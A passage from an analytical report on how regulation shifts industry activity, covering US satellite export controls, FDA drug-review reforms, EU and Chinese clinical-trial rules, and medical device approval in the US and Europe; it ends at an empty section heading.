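| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
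| Those in high geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Industry sources reported a steeper decline. American companies won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). A trade association quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) said the share fell from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years.

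Part of the fall in share had nothing to do with export rules. In the late 1990s American companies launched large groups of small satellites into low orbits for telephone networks such as Iridium, and then those launches ended. Excluding them reduces the fall from 19 percentage points to 10.

The timing reduces the likely effect further. A satellite is usually launched two or three years after the customer orders it, so customers ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 under the lighter Commerce rules. Yet 6 of the 10 points of the decline had already occurred by then, leaving about 4 points for satellites ordered mostly after the change. The drop in contracts in early 2000 looks much worse, but it covers only seven months. If it had lasted, the American share of launches in 2002–06 would have been far below 62 percent.

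Hoffner blames much of the decline on the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted Iridium and its rival Globalstar. World manufacturing revenue was about $10 billion a year both before and after the change, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The collapse can therefore explain the lower American share only if it hurt American manufacturers more than others. This is plausible, since the bankrupt networks were American and had bought mainly American satellites.

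European governments also invested directly in their commercial satellite makers. European companies introduced three new satellite models in about five years, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. American companies reported that the European Space Agency was paying for new components specifically to avoid ITAR, so some of this investment was probably a response to the export rules. But Hoffner argues that Europe would have built up its industry anyway, for security and employment.

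The American share of manufacturing revenue was approaching its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. This is the best evidence against a large lasting effect, although the measure includes satellites built for governments, so American military orders may have contributed to the recovery. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had also dropped its ITAR-free line by 2013. The State Department found that its main model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some suppliers had not obtained the required licenses. The rules probably led American manufacturers to lose some orders and a few points of market share for several years, but not to suffer the collapse that the industry described in 2000.

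### Lost sales and small suppliers

In the government's 2007 study, 202 companies and business units reported $2.35 billion in lost sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. That was about 1 percent of their total revenue, but by Hoffner's figures it was 17 percent of their foreign sales. In the government's 2014 study, companies estimated losses of $988 million to $2 billion from 2009 to 2012.

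An industry association's estimate was much higher. Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* puts lost satellite revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, about $1.9 billion a year. The 2007 figure leaves out contracts that companies never tried to win, so it may be too low. But companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame the rules for lost sales. Industry surveys could also be small; SpaceNews reported that the association drew one set of findings from just 20 members.

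Neither government study divided lost sales by company size. The 2014 study grouped them by the size of the loss: about 350 organizations reported losing sales, 226 of them less than $2 million in total and two of them more than $100 million each. The 2007 study did compare compliance costs for companies at different levels of the supply chain, which roughly matches size:

| Level | Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales, 2003–06 |
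|---|---|
| Prime contractors, which sell complete satellites or services | 0.9–1.5% |
| Subcontractors, which make major components | 1.9–3.1% |
| Suppliers of simpler parts and materials | 6.2–8.0% |

A think tank's working group concluded that export controls had hit suppliers at the two lower levels especially hard, according to an industry association's account in SpaceNews. Yet slides by Chris Nelson of the Commerce Department list them among the problems that more often affected larger companies. Both findings could be true, because many small companies did not export. In the 2014 study, 47 percent of very large organizations used the export control system, compared with 18 percent of very small ones. Some small companies relied on larger customers to handle the licenses, and others gave up on foreign sales. One company wrote that the complexity of ITAR exceeded the potential value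 of the business.

Few space companies moved abroad. Only 19 of the 3,780 organizations in the 2014 study said export controls had caused them to relocate production or research, while 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. One very large company kept a full production line in France for its non-American customers. Moving was difficult because a satellite factory needs test facilities costing tens of millions of dollars, and American engineers need a license to share their designs with a factory abroad. Most companies had little to gain from moving, since foreign customers provided only 6 to 10.5 percent of the industry's sales in 2003–06. The industry's workforce grew by 22 percent in those years.

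### The 2014 reform

In November 2014 the government moved commercial communications satellites and many parts back to the Commerce list. Companies could then export many of these items to NATO members and other close allies without a license. Companies still could not sell the items to China or launch them on Chinese rockets, so a customer who wanted a Chinese launch had to avoid American parts.

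The American share of revenue had recovered before the reform, so the reform cannot have caused it. Small suppliers had more to gain from the reform. The 2014 study found 1,288 organizations that made products the reform might cover but did not use the export control system, and 93 percent of them were small businesses. Whether they began exporting would be a better test of the reform than market share, which depends mostly on a few companies that build complete satellites.

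## Faster drug and trial reviews since 1992

If slow review sends drug launches and trials abroad, faster review should bring some of them back. The United States and China have sped up their reviews since 1992 by hiring more reviewers and setting deadlines. In 2004, the European Union introduced a permit system for clinical trials that many researchers found slower than the rules it replaced. After the American reform, companies launched many more new drugs first in the United States. The results for trials are harder to interpret because wages, insurance coverage, tax refunds and the supply of patients also affect where companies test drugs.

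### User fees and deadlines at the FDA

In 1990–92 the FDA took an average of 31 months to review the new drugs it approved, and the drug lag of the 1960s had persisted. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson 2009) cites research that found new drugs reached Britain an average of 27.7 months before the United States in 1977–87. AIDS activists pressed the FDA to speed up its reviews of AIDS drugs, and when it did, other patient groups and the industry asked for faster reviews too.

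The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 requires companies to pay a fee when they submit a drug, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90 percent of applications by a deadline, which was six months for drugs that offered an advance over existing treatments and twelve months for the rest. In 1997, it agreed to cut the longer deadline to ten months. These deadlines are weaker than the one Congress abolished in 1962, because a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses them. But the fee program expires every five years, and the agency needs a good record to get it renewed.

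The average review fell to 24 months for drugs approved in 1993–95 and to about 17 months from 1996. Reviews were already getting shorter before the user-fee law. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, cite an estimate that the user-fee program caused about two-thirds of the fall between 1991 and 2002, after accounting for this earlier trend.

Adding staff seems to have sped up reviews a great deal. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of funding mattered much more than its source, so Congress could presumably have achieved similar speed with tax money. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that the researchers also found no evidence that larger companies got faster approvals. That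 is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's 2004 study of 766 drugs, which found a large advantage for big companies. The inclusion of unapproved drugs can't explain the disagreement, because both studies included them.

A user fee is a fixed compliance cost, and by 2007 it had reached about $896,000 for an application with clinical data, although some small companies were exempt. Most small companies probably still gained more from faster review than they paid in fees. If a drug will be worth only $10 million at launch and the company's investors want a 20 percent annual return, cutting the review from 31 months to 17 raises the drug's present value by about $1.5 million, which is more than the fee.

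### First launches return to the United States

Olson traced where companies first launched 318 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001:

| When the company applied to the FDA | New drugs | First launched in US | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user-fee law | 103 | 28 | 27% |
| First five years of the program | 142 | 57 | 40% |
| After the 1997 renewal | 73 | 42 | 58% |

The last row is probably too high. A drug submitted in 2000 is in the sample only if the FDA approved it by the end of 2001, so the sample leaves out slow reviews from those years.

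A separate count by Grabowski and Wang, which Olson cites, shows a similar pattern. Between 1982–92 and 1993–2003, first launches rose from 44 to 156 in the United States and fell from 260 to 151 in the European Union. The combined total hardly changed, from 304 to 307. First launches seem to have moved from Europe to America, with little or no increase in the number of drugs. This happened even though the EU had set up a medicines agency with its own deadlines in the 1990s.

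Faster reviews explain only part of the shift toward launching drugs first in the United States. Olson estimated that each month cut from a review made a first launch there one percentage point more likely, so the 14-month fall in review time accounts for about 14 points. With review time held constant, the predicted chance of an American first launch still rose from 20 percent before the law to 51 percent in the program's fifth year. Olson attributed this increase to other effects of the reform, such as shorter trials and a rise in the chance of approval from 66 to 80 percent.

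That explanation is less secure than the one based on review speed. The variable behind it counts the years since the law passed, so it also captures anything else that made the United States more attractive after 1992. Olson included a general time trend, but this removes only changes that continued at a steady pace throughout the period. Prices are one possible rival cause, since several studies found that companies delay launches in countries that control drug prices. Drugs for rare diseases, which have had an American tax credit and seven years of market exclusivity since 1983, were 19 points more likely than other drugs to launch first in the United States. For American-owned companies the difference was 21 points.

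Faster review did not noticeably increase the supply of new drugs. Companies submitted 44 new compounds to the FDA in 1996 and 22 in 2002. The reform reversed the shift in the country of first launch that followed the 1962 law, but these figures don't show that it brought back research or factories.

### Safety after faster review

The deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. From 1993 to 2004, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Approvals did not cluster this way in the four decades before the law.

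The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved in those two months later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. These percentages represent about 14 and 6 drugs, so a few cases either way would change the ratio considerably. The difference may also exist because reviewers needed the whole period for drugs they had doubts about. The researchers, led by Carpenter, checked for this and found that the drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to have needed an advisory committee. According to Psychiatric Times, they thought that fees and extra staff without deadlines might have sped up reviews with fewer problems. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the analysis.

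Jia and colleagues cite a study by Grabowski and Wang that found no link between the length of a review and later adverse events. They also cite work finding that a newer FDA program for promising drugs cut development times by 23 percent without harming safety. Both findings are compatible with Carpenter's, since an agency with enough reviewers can work faster without rushing its final decision.

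However, launching first carries a risk for patients. When Britain got a drug two years before the United States, the FDA could see how British patients fared. Olson found in earlier work that drugs with a shorter gap between foreign and American launch had more adverse reactions after FDA approval. Some country has to go first, so part of this risk moved from patients elsewhere to Americans.

### Europe's Clinical Trials Directive

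A drug company can avoid a strict rule on trials by testing elsewhere, as American companies found after 1962. The EU adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001 to make European rules more uniform, and it was due to take effect by May 2004. It required a company to get approval from a national authority and an ethics committee in every country where it ran a trial, with decisions normally due within 60 days. Germany had previously required only notification, and Britain had exempted trials on healthy volunteers. In the months before Germany switched to approval in August 2004, companies rushed to notify the authorities of new trials.

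The directive set a deadline but did not create a common review, so a company testing a drug in four countries needed at least eight decisions. The European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the “Clinical Trials Directive” 2001/20/EC* (2012) found that national authorities gave conflicting feedback on about 80 percent of multinational trials. If one country asked for a change, the company could have to amend applications that other countries had already approved. One trial with 280 sites required copying 100,000 pages.

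The commission used a survey comparing 2003 with 2007, which found that companies needed about twice as many staff to handle trial approvals, with a larger increase for small companies. Administrative costs for universities and other non-commercial researchers rose 98 percent, and companies' insurance fees rose 800 percent. The average time from a finished trial plan to the first patient rose 90 percent, from about 80 days to 152. The commission also reported better protection for trial participants.

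The best-known figure for the damage is misleading because it starts from a peak. Trial applications in the EU fell by about a quarter, from 5,028 in 2007 to 3,800 in 2011, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. But the new rules began to apply three years before the peak, and the 2011 figure was only 4 percent below the 3,969 applications the EU counted in 2005. The EU's own database has no figures from before May 2004.

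Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, reports that the survey the commission used did cover both sides of the change, with 8,022 applications in 2003 and 9,363 in 2007. But it counted a multinational trial once for each country involved and did not name the countries, so it can't show where trials rose or fell. Hartmann instead used records from the six countries with the most trials. The table gives yearly averages for the three years before and after each country changed its law:

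| Country | All applications | Non-commercial applications |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 587 → 744 | 153 → 260 |
| Spain | 576 → 626 | 130 → 104 |
| Netherlands | 697 → 597 | 292 → 246 |
| Germany | 1,497 → 1,428 | – |
| France | 1,165 → 973 | 310 → 247 |
| Britain (mostly without phase 1) | 1,248 → 832 | 592 → 256 |

Four-fifths of Britain's loss came from non-commercial trials. British researchers also faced new layers of approval within the National Health Service, so the directive isn't the only possible cause. Italy had to follow the same directive, but it waived fees for academic researchers and funded independent trials with a 5 percent levy on drug companies' promotional spending. Its academic trials grew until 2009, when a new insurance requirement led many institutions to start fewer.

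Drug companies could move trials to India, China or South America, where costs were lower and there were more patients. The commission thought regulation contributed to this trend but admitted it had no proof. The directive's clearest harm was the loss of academic trials, which anyone looking only at trials that moved abroad would miss. Academic researchers usually have no hospitals abroad to turn to, so when the rules became too burdensome, they didn't run their trials.

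Europe also lost ground relative to other regions. Over the same decade, applications in the United States grew by an average of 7 percent a year. China and South Korea had joined international drug development only a few years before Hartmann wrote, and by then their applications were growing by 30 percent or more a year. Growth in Asia would have reduced Europe's share under any rules. American growth is less easily explained by cheap labor, since American trials were not cheap.

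The European Parliament adopted a replacement in April 2014, according to *Input analysis for two public consultations on the EU Clinical Trials Regulation*. The new regulation lets a company submit one application for all the countries involved. The EU planned to start using it in 2016, but problems with the online portal delayed it until January 2022.

### Japan and Australia

Japan tightened its trial rules in 1997 to match new international standards, and the number of trials fell sharply. Japanese commentators called this a "hollowing out" of clinical research. The stricter rules may not have been the only cause, because from 1998 Japan also accepted more foreign trial data, so companies had less need to repeat their trials there. Japanese hospitals were also slow and expensive places to run trials. The government later paid for networks of trial hospitals and trained more staff. Hartmann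 reports that applications in Japan grew by 4 percent a year in 2001–09, faster than in most of the large European countries but slower than in Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore, where they grew by 6 or 7 percent, so Japan's growth is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

Since 1991, companies have been able to start most trials in Australia after getting approval from an ethics committee and notifying the national regulator, which doesn't review the data beforehand. Foreign start-ups often run their first human trials there.

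They also have a financial reason to do so. Australia refunds up to 43.5 percent of research spending to companies with sales below A$20 million, or about A$2.2 million on a A$5 million trial. Waiting 30 days for the FDA costs a company with a 20 percent cost of capital about 1.5 percent of its drug's value, or A$0.75 million for a drug worth A$50 million. The lighter paperwork saves more time than avoiding the 30-day wait does, but the refund may matter more to many small companies.

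### China's reforms of 2015 to 2018

China had one of the slowest systems among large drug markets. In a comparison of drugs approved in 2016, Jia and colleagues found that review in emerging markets such as China and South Africa could take up to four times as long as in rich countries. In China, even permission to begin human trials took about 500 days. In 2014 the Chinese regulator, which had about 70 reviewers, received 8,868 applications of all kinds and completed 5,261, bringing its backlog to 18,597.

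China's reform, which began in 2015, borrowed from the American user-fee law. The regulator raised its fees, published clearer criteria and had about 800 reviewers by 2018. It also made companies check their trial data for fraud. It had cleared the backlog by the end of 2017, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*. Since July 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 days, as *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* explains. By contrast, when the FDA misses a deadline for approving a drug for sale, the company must still wait for a decision.

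Jia and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing 109 categories of drug. Some had much longer waits than others, apparently because of staff shortages, and so had more to gain. Where the wait fell by an extra 227 days, applications to start trials rose by an extra 68 percent in 2018–21, or 51 percent after adjusting for differences between the categories before the reform. (These are coefficients from an exponential model, and the exact increases they imply are 97 and 67 percent.) The categories had followed similar trends before 2015. Most of the increase came after the backlog was gone, so it didn't just consist of old applications getting through.

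About half of the increase came from companies founded after 2015. These companies were also more likely to work on drugs with biological targets that nobody had yet registered in the United States. This fits the worked example, in which delay alone led the small firm, but not the large one, to drop its project.

Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, give the most credit to a different reform. In 2016 China's public insurance began to cover many expensive new drugs in return for price cuts of 50 to 60 percent. Sales rose enough to double a covered drug's revenue on average, despite the lower price. Using a comparison of 332 disease categories, the researchers attribute 43 percent of the growth in cancer trials between 2016 and 2024 to insurance, and 24 percent to scientific knowledge and returning researchers. They estimate that faster trial approval increased the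 number of trials by only about 8 percent.

The two groups disagree partly because they counted different things. Jia and colleagues counted applications to begin testing new drugs, which the review reform directly targeted, while Barwick and colleagues counted trials of every phase. The gap seems too wide for this to explain all of it. Jia and colleagues found no significant correlation between the categories with the largest cuts in waiting time and those with more insured drugs, so their result probably doesn't just reflect the insurance reform. Most plausibly, faster permits brought more new drugs and new companies into testing, and insurance did more to increase the total number of trials.

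China's national programs have also helped by funding new drugs and trial centers since 2008. *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* found that the number of phase 1 trials, usually the first tests in people, grew by an average of 37 percent a year from 2011 to 2020, a period that includes four years before the reform.

### The response to China

In 2010 China had less than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials. By 2020 it was registering more trials a year than either the United States or Europe, and by 2024 it was starting more than 5,000 a year. The United States still leads in long-run totals for phase 1 trials, with 44 percent of those registered worldwide from 1999 to 2022, compared with 4 percent for India, according to *Increasing early phase clinical trials capacity in India*. These totals are a poor guide to current shares because they include many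 years when China ran few trials.

Chinese companies accounted for 88 percent of the increase in China's private-sector trials after 2015, while the number run by multinationals stayed fairly flat. Most of the growth therefore did not come from Western companies moving their trials to China. There is an indirect shift, however, because licensing deals with multinationals doubled. When an American company licenses a drug that a Chinese company has already tested, it may no longer run its own early trial at home.

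The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but only nine months in China. This comparison probably exaggerates the usual gap, because it sets the slow end of the American range against a single figure for China. The FDA's formal review can explain little of the gap, since American companies may begin a trial if the FDA has not objected within 30 days. In 2018, China allowed its regulator 60 days.

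The FDA itself points to delays before and after that review. Its guidance was not written for first trials, so companies send more data than the agency needs for fear that it will halt the trial. Once they have permission, they still have to get ethics approval, sign contracts with hospitals and find volunteers. China has similar delays. Only 56 percent of its new-drug trials in 2023 began recruiting within six months, according to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*.

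On September 15, 2026, the FDA launched a pilot program in which universities and other research institutions help companies prepare their applications (Wu 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The agency is also clarifying what it requires for a first trial. Clearer requirements could save a good deal of time if Stern's findings on guidance for medical devices also hold for drug trials. In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reported significant interest in the pilot (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*).

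The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would speed up approval of multinational trials. Faster approval would help academic researchers as well as companies, but Italy's experience suggests that academic trials also depend on public money and affordable insurance.

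## Medical devices under American and European approval

In 2010, American medical device makers often sold a new product in Europe years before they could sell it at home. Europe has since tightened its rules, and large manufacturers increasingly launch in the United States first. Devices also provide some of the best evidence about which firms are discouraged by approval rules.

### The two systems

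Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. A Class II device usually needs 510(k) clearance, for which the company shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A Class III device needs full approval, normally with clinical trials. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 devices and gave full approval to 15.

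A device unlike anything on the market starts in Class III, where approval is expensive, because the FDA doesn't know its risks. Since 1997, the maker has been able to petition for a lower class.

In Europe, which has no equivalent of the FDA for devices, the manufacturer pays a notified body, a private organization that a government has authorized to certify devices. The certificate allows sale throughout the EU. Makers of the simplest devices declare compliance themselves. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (Gandjour, 2026) reports that before the current rules, Europe did not require clinical proof of effectiveness even for high-risk devices. Notified bodies have a commercial reason to please manufacturers. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes one that described itself as working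 on the manufacturer's behalf and treated clinical data as commercially sensitive.

Both systems apply to devices sold in their markets, so a company can't avoid either by moving its factory, but it can choose which market to enter first.

### American devices that went to Europe first

The best-known figures from this period come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), which surveyed 204 American device companies. Most were small, with a median of 33 employees.

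| | FDA | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk device, first contact to clearance | 31 months | 7 months |
| High-risk device, first contact to approval | 54 months | 11 months |
| Companies calling the regulator highly or mostly predictable | 22% | 85% |

On average, the companies' devices became available to Americans two years later than to patients elsewhere.

The survey has weaknesses. A device makers' association and a venture capital association supported it and recruited companies through their members, and Makower ran a device company. Only 31 percent of the members of the device makers' association took part, as did about 17 percent of the companies that the venture investors could have reached. Companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer, although some refused because they feared retribution from the FDA. The 31-month figure is based on only 15 companies. Companies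 that filed without first talking to the FDA reported an average of 10 months.

The FDA objected that companies approach it earlier in a device's development than they do European reviewers, according to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010). The objection is fair if the 54 months are used to measure the agency's speed. Companies needed about 14 months to get permission for a trial and another 21 to run the main one, while FDA records show an average of 9 months from final application to approval. But a company choosing where to launch cares about the whole wait, and most of the difference seems to have come from the evidence the FDA required.

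Today's Medical Developments (2011) reported on a survey by Northwestern University researchers in which 76 percent of respondents said their company had launched a device abroad first in the previous three years. Only 22 percent cited the cost of American trials as a reason, and 14 percent cited quicker and easier rules abroad.

Official records are more reliable than either survey. Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, examined 230 devices that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023. Companies launched 184 of them, or 80 percent, abroad first. Where the records gave a date, the median gap between foreign and American approval was 5.1 years. The median FDA review took just under one year, so even an instant decision would have closed only about a fifth of the gap. These figures leave out devices that never reached the United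 States, so they probably understate what Americans were missing.

### Europe's 2017 regulation

In 2010 the French company PIP was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Devices approved in Europe first were 2.9 times as likely to face later safety alerts or recalls as those approved in the United States first, according to research that Gandjour cites. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which was adopted in 2017 and became mandatory in May 2021, requires more clinical evidence, closer supervision of notified bodies, and new certificates for devices already on the market. PIP's fraud is a better argument for supervision and inspections than for larger trials, since a trial of properly made implants would not have revealed it.

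Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules, and applications piled up. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which certification took an average of 19 to 22 months. Large companies waited a median of about six months for a technical review to start, and about four more for the certificate after a positive recommendation, so much of the delay was administrative. These figures are approximate, because the survey's stages add up to more than its reported total. Still, that total is close to double the 11 months that American companies reported for high-risk devices in 2010.

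Having to recertify old devices raised the cost per unit of those that sell in small numbers, a problem that slow review of new products would not have caused. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* gives a cost of about €80,000 to certify an implant and €25,000 a year to maintain the certificate, or €205,000 over five years. That is about €4 per implant for a company that sells 10,000 a year, but €410 for a company that sells 100.

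Companies have withdrawn products with small markets, as this arithmetic would predict. The major American manufacturers DePuy, Stryker and Integra took their thumb, wrist and radial head (elbow) prostheses off the European market. These companies could afford the certificates, so the problem was the small market for the products rather than the size of the firms. *Medical device regulation and dialysis practice* also reports that niche dialysis devices have disappeared and that there are critical shortages in the treatment of children with kidney disease.

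A German trade association warned that up to 30 percent of devices could become unavailable. The EU has since given most existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, to meet its new rules. The 30 percent figure predates that extension and doesn't measure actual withdrawals.

It is unclear whether the regulation has saved lives overall. In a model for Germany, Gandjour assumes that devices cause 300 to 2,500 deaths a year, although official reports averaged 17, and that the regulation prevents three-quarters of them, or 225 to 1,875 a year. Withdrawn products would cause 163 to 1,884 extra deaths a year, which is nearly the same range. Certification delays would cause another 700 to 4,200 deaths in total.

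### First launches move toward the United States

Large manufacturers have cut their use of the EU as the first launch market by nearly half, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. Azamatov and colleagues also describe a 2026 survey in which manufacturers said they increasingly sought their first approval outside the EU. Companies chose whether to answer that survey, and most stood to benefit from looser rules.

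In American records, the number of high-risk devices launched first in the United States rose from 2 in 2013 to 12 in 2023, and their share of approvals rose too. A foreign-launched device that the FDA approved in 2023 would typically have received its foreign approval around 2018, before Europe's new rules became mandatory. The records may therefore understate how far companies' current preferences have shifted. *Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation* cites a count of approvals from 2010 to 2022 in which the United States overtook the EU.

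The FDA's own reforms probably contributed to the change. The agency designates some promising devices as "breakthrough" devices and reviews them faster. Of the 19 breakthrough devices in Kadakia's sample, 7 (37%) were launched first in the United States, compared with 39 (18%) of the other 211.

Small manufacturers seem less likely to have changed their first market, because launching elsewhere first is much less useful to them when that market is also expensive to enter. In 2010, a small American company could go to Europe first because it was cheaper. A small European company now facing delays at home would have to go through the FDA instead. The companies Makower studied spent an average of $24 million on FDA-related stages for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one.

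The European rules may also be pushing small firms to sell themselves to larger ones, but mergers in the industry began before the regulation. Azamatov and colleagues found no study that separated the regulation's effect from other causes, such as hospitals' preference for buying equipment and software together.

### Europe's attempt to speed up certification

A regulation published in May 2026 sets deadlines for notified bodies from February 25, 2027. They will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 to audit the company's quality system, 90 to assess the technical documents and 20 to issue a decision. The total is 260 days, plus a limited number of permitted pauses. Unlike the FDA's drug deadlines, which came with money for more reviewers, the regulation does not itself add any capacity. The deadlines will also take effect just as companies are rushing to recertify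 their older devices.

The European Commission proposed broader changes in December 2025, including faster review for breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions. The proposal would not extend patents to compensate for time spent in certification. Azamatov and colleagues cite a model in which a three-year patent extension for the riskiest devices increases development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 percent. When the model includes the American market, total effort rises by 5.6 percent. Nobody has checked the model against companies' actual research spending.

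On December 8, 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on medical device rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). They want to end routine five-year recertification for most devices and reassess higher-risk ones, such as artificial heart valves, only once, after five years. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved changes that leave most of the Commission's proposal intact, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Negotiations can begin once the full Parliament adopts its position. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. The association may be right, but its members earn money from such checks.

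### The cost of going first

The first drug for a disease may get a faster review than later ones. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), Stern found the opposite for devices in a study of 847 full approvals across 249 product categories. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* reports that the first device in a category spent 34 percent longer in review than the next entrants. The difference of 7.2 months implies a review of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the next.

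The delay uses up 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. On those figures, that time is about three to four years. Stern put the delay's direct cost at about $6.7 million, or 7 percent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Discounting alone reduces the product's value by 5.6 percent for a company with a 10 percent cost of capital and by 10.4 percent for one with a 20 percent cost of capital.

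Uncertainty about what an application must contain seems to cause more of this delay than unfamiliar technology, which explains little of it. Later entrants' approval times fell by about 40 percent once the FDA had published guidance. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes Stern's example of a defibrillator that took longer because it belonged to a new category, even though the FDA already knew the technology.

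The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device pays to find out what the FDA will accept, and its rivals can use much of that knowledge for free, so companies have a reason to let someone else go first. Small firms seem to respond to this incentive. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that private companies with revenues below $500 million made 14 percent of follow-on devices but only 7 percent of pioneering ones.

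The pattern has other possible explanations. A pioneering device may need more research and larger trials, which would favor big companies under any review system. Some small firms also sell their inventions before approval, so the buyer appears in the records as the pioneer. The study shows fairly clearly that pioneers wait longer, but it is weaker evidence that the wait keeps small firms from going first.

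### When the FDA eased its rules

Rogers provides more direct evidence on small firms by studying device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. Some, including soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, so they no longer needed full approval. Others, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I and were mostly exempt from review.

| Change relative to similar devices | Class III to II | Class II to I |
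|---|---|---|
| Patents | +140% to +337% | +62%, uncertain |
| New firms entering | +600% | +72% |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | −32% |
| Hospitalizations linked to the device | Uncertain, possible rise | −61% to −71% |

The percentages look so large partly because the starting numbers were small. For the first group, a 600 percent increase in new firms means a rise from about one per decade to seven. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, restated the patent result from an earlier version as an increase of 15 patents a year for each device type, from a base of 8.

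After devices moved from Class III to Class II, applications rose by about 850 percent among firms with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50 percent among those with the most. Rogers also checked whether the newcomers were subsidiaries of large companies. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was a subsidiary, and larger firms bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

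Device patents were rising anyway, so a before-and-after count would have shown an increase even if the new class had made no difference. Rogers instead compared the reclassified devices with three other groups: devices that treated similar conditions, devices with similar earlier levels of patenting, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. The first comparison helps rule out changes in medical practice, and the last helps address the concern that the FDA chose unusual devices. The results were similar in all three comparisons, and patenting in the reclassified and matched groups had followed similar trends for ten years before the change.

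Rogers also excluded changes from Class III to II that companies had requested, because a company may ask for a lower class when it already has a product ready. In those cases, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests the exclusion was justified.

The study has limits. The FDA moved only 12 of the device types in the main sample from Class III to II on its own initiative. Part of the early increase in applications probably came from devices already on sale in Europe entering the American market. Patents rose more gradually, which looks more like new research.

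The evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on patents. A Cato Institute summary of an earlier version of the paper reported that procedure prices fell 40 percent after devices moved from Class III to Class II, based on data from one university hospital system. That effect disappeared with broader insurance data. The 32 percent fall after moves from Class II to Class I shrinks to about 13 percent when human experts, rather than an AI model, match devices to medical procedures.

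### Why safety improved with less review

Surprisingly, injuries fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I, which Rogers attributes mainly to lawsuits. FDA clearance had historically given manufacturers a defense in court. They lost that defense when a device moved to Class I, so they faced greater liability if it hurt someone. Manufacturers kept the defense when devices moved from Class III to Class II, and the safety of those devices did not clearly change.

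If liability explains the gains, safety should improve most at large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. Rogers found this pattern in both injury reports and patents that mention safety. A later group of devices had already lost the legal defense when the FDA deregulated them in 2015, and their safety did not improve. This is good evidence against the idea that competition alone made devices safer, or that companies reported fewer injuries once the FDA paid less attention.

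So lawsuits replaced review least well for the small firms that gained most from lighter review. Rogers suggests requiring these firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products.

The results also depend on how long a type of device has existed. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II worsens safety only if the type is less than about 30 years old, and that the cutoff for moves from Class II to Class I is about 63 years. These cutoffs are rough because they come from fitting a line to a small number of varied devices. For moves out of Class III, younger device types had the largest gains in patenting, but easing their review also carried the most risk.

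### What uncertainty adds to delay

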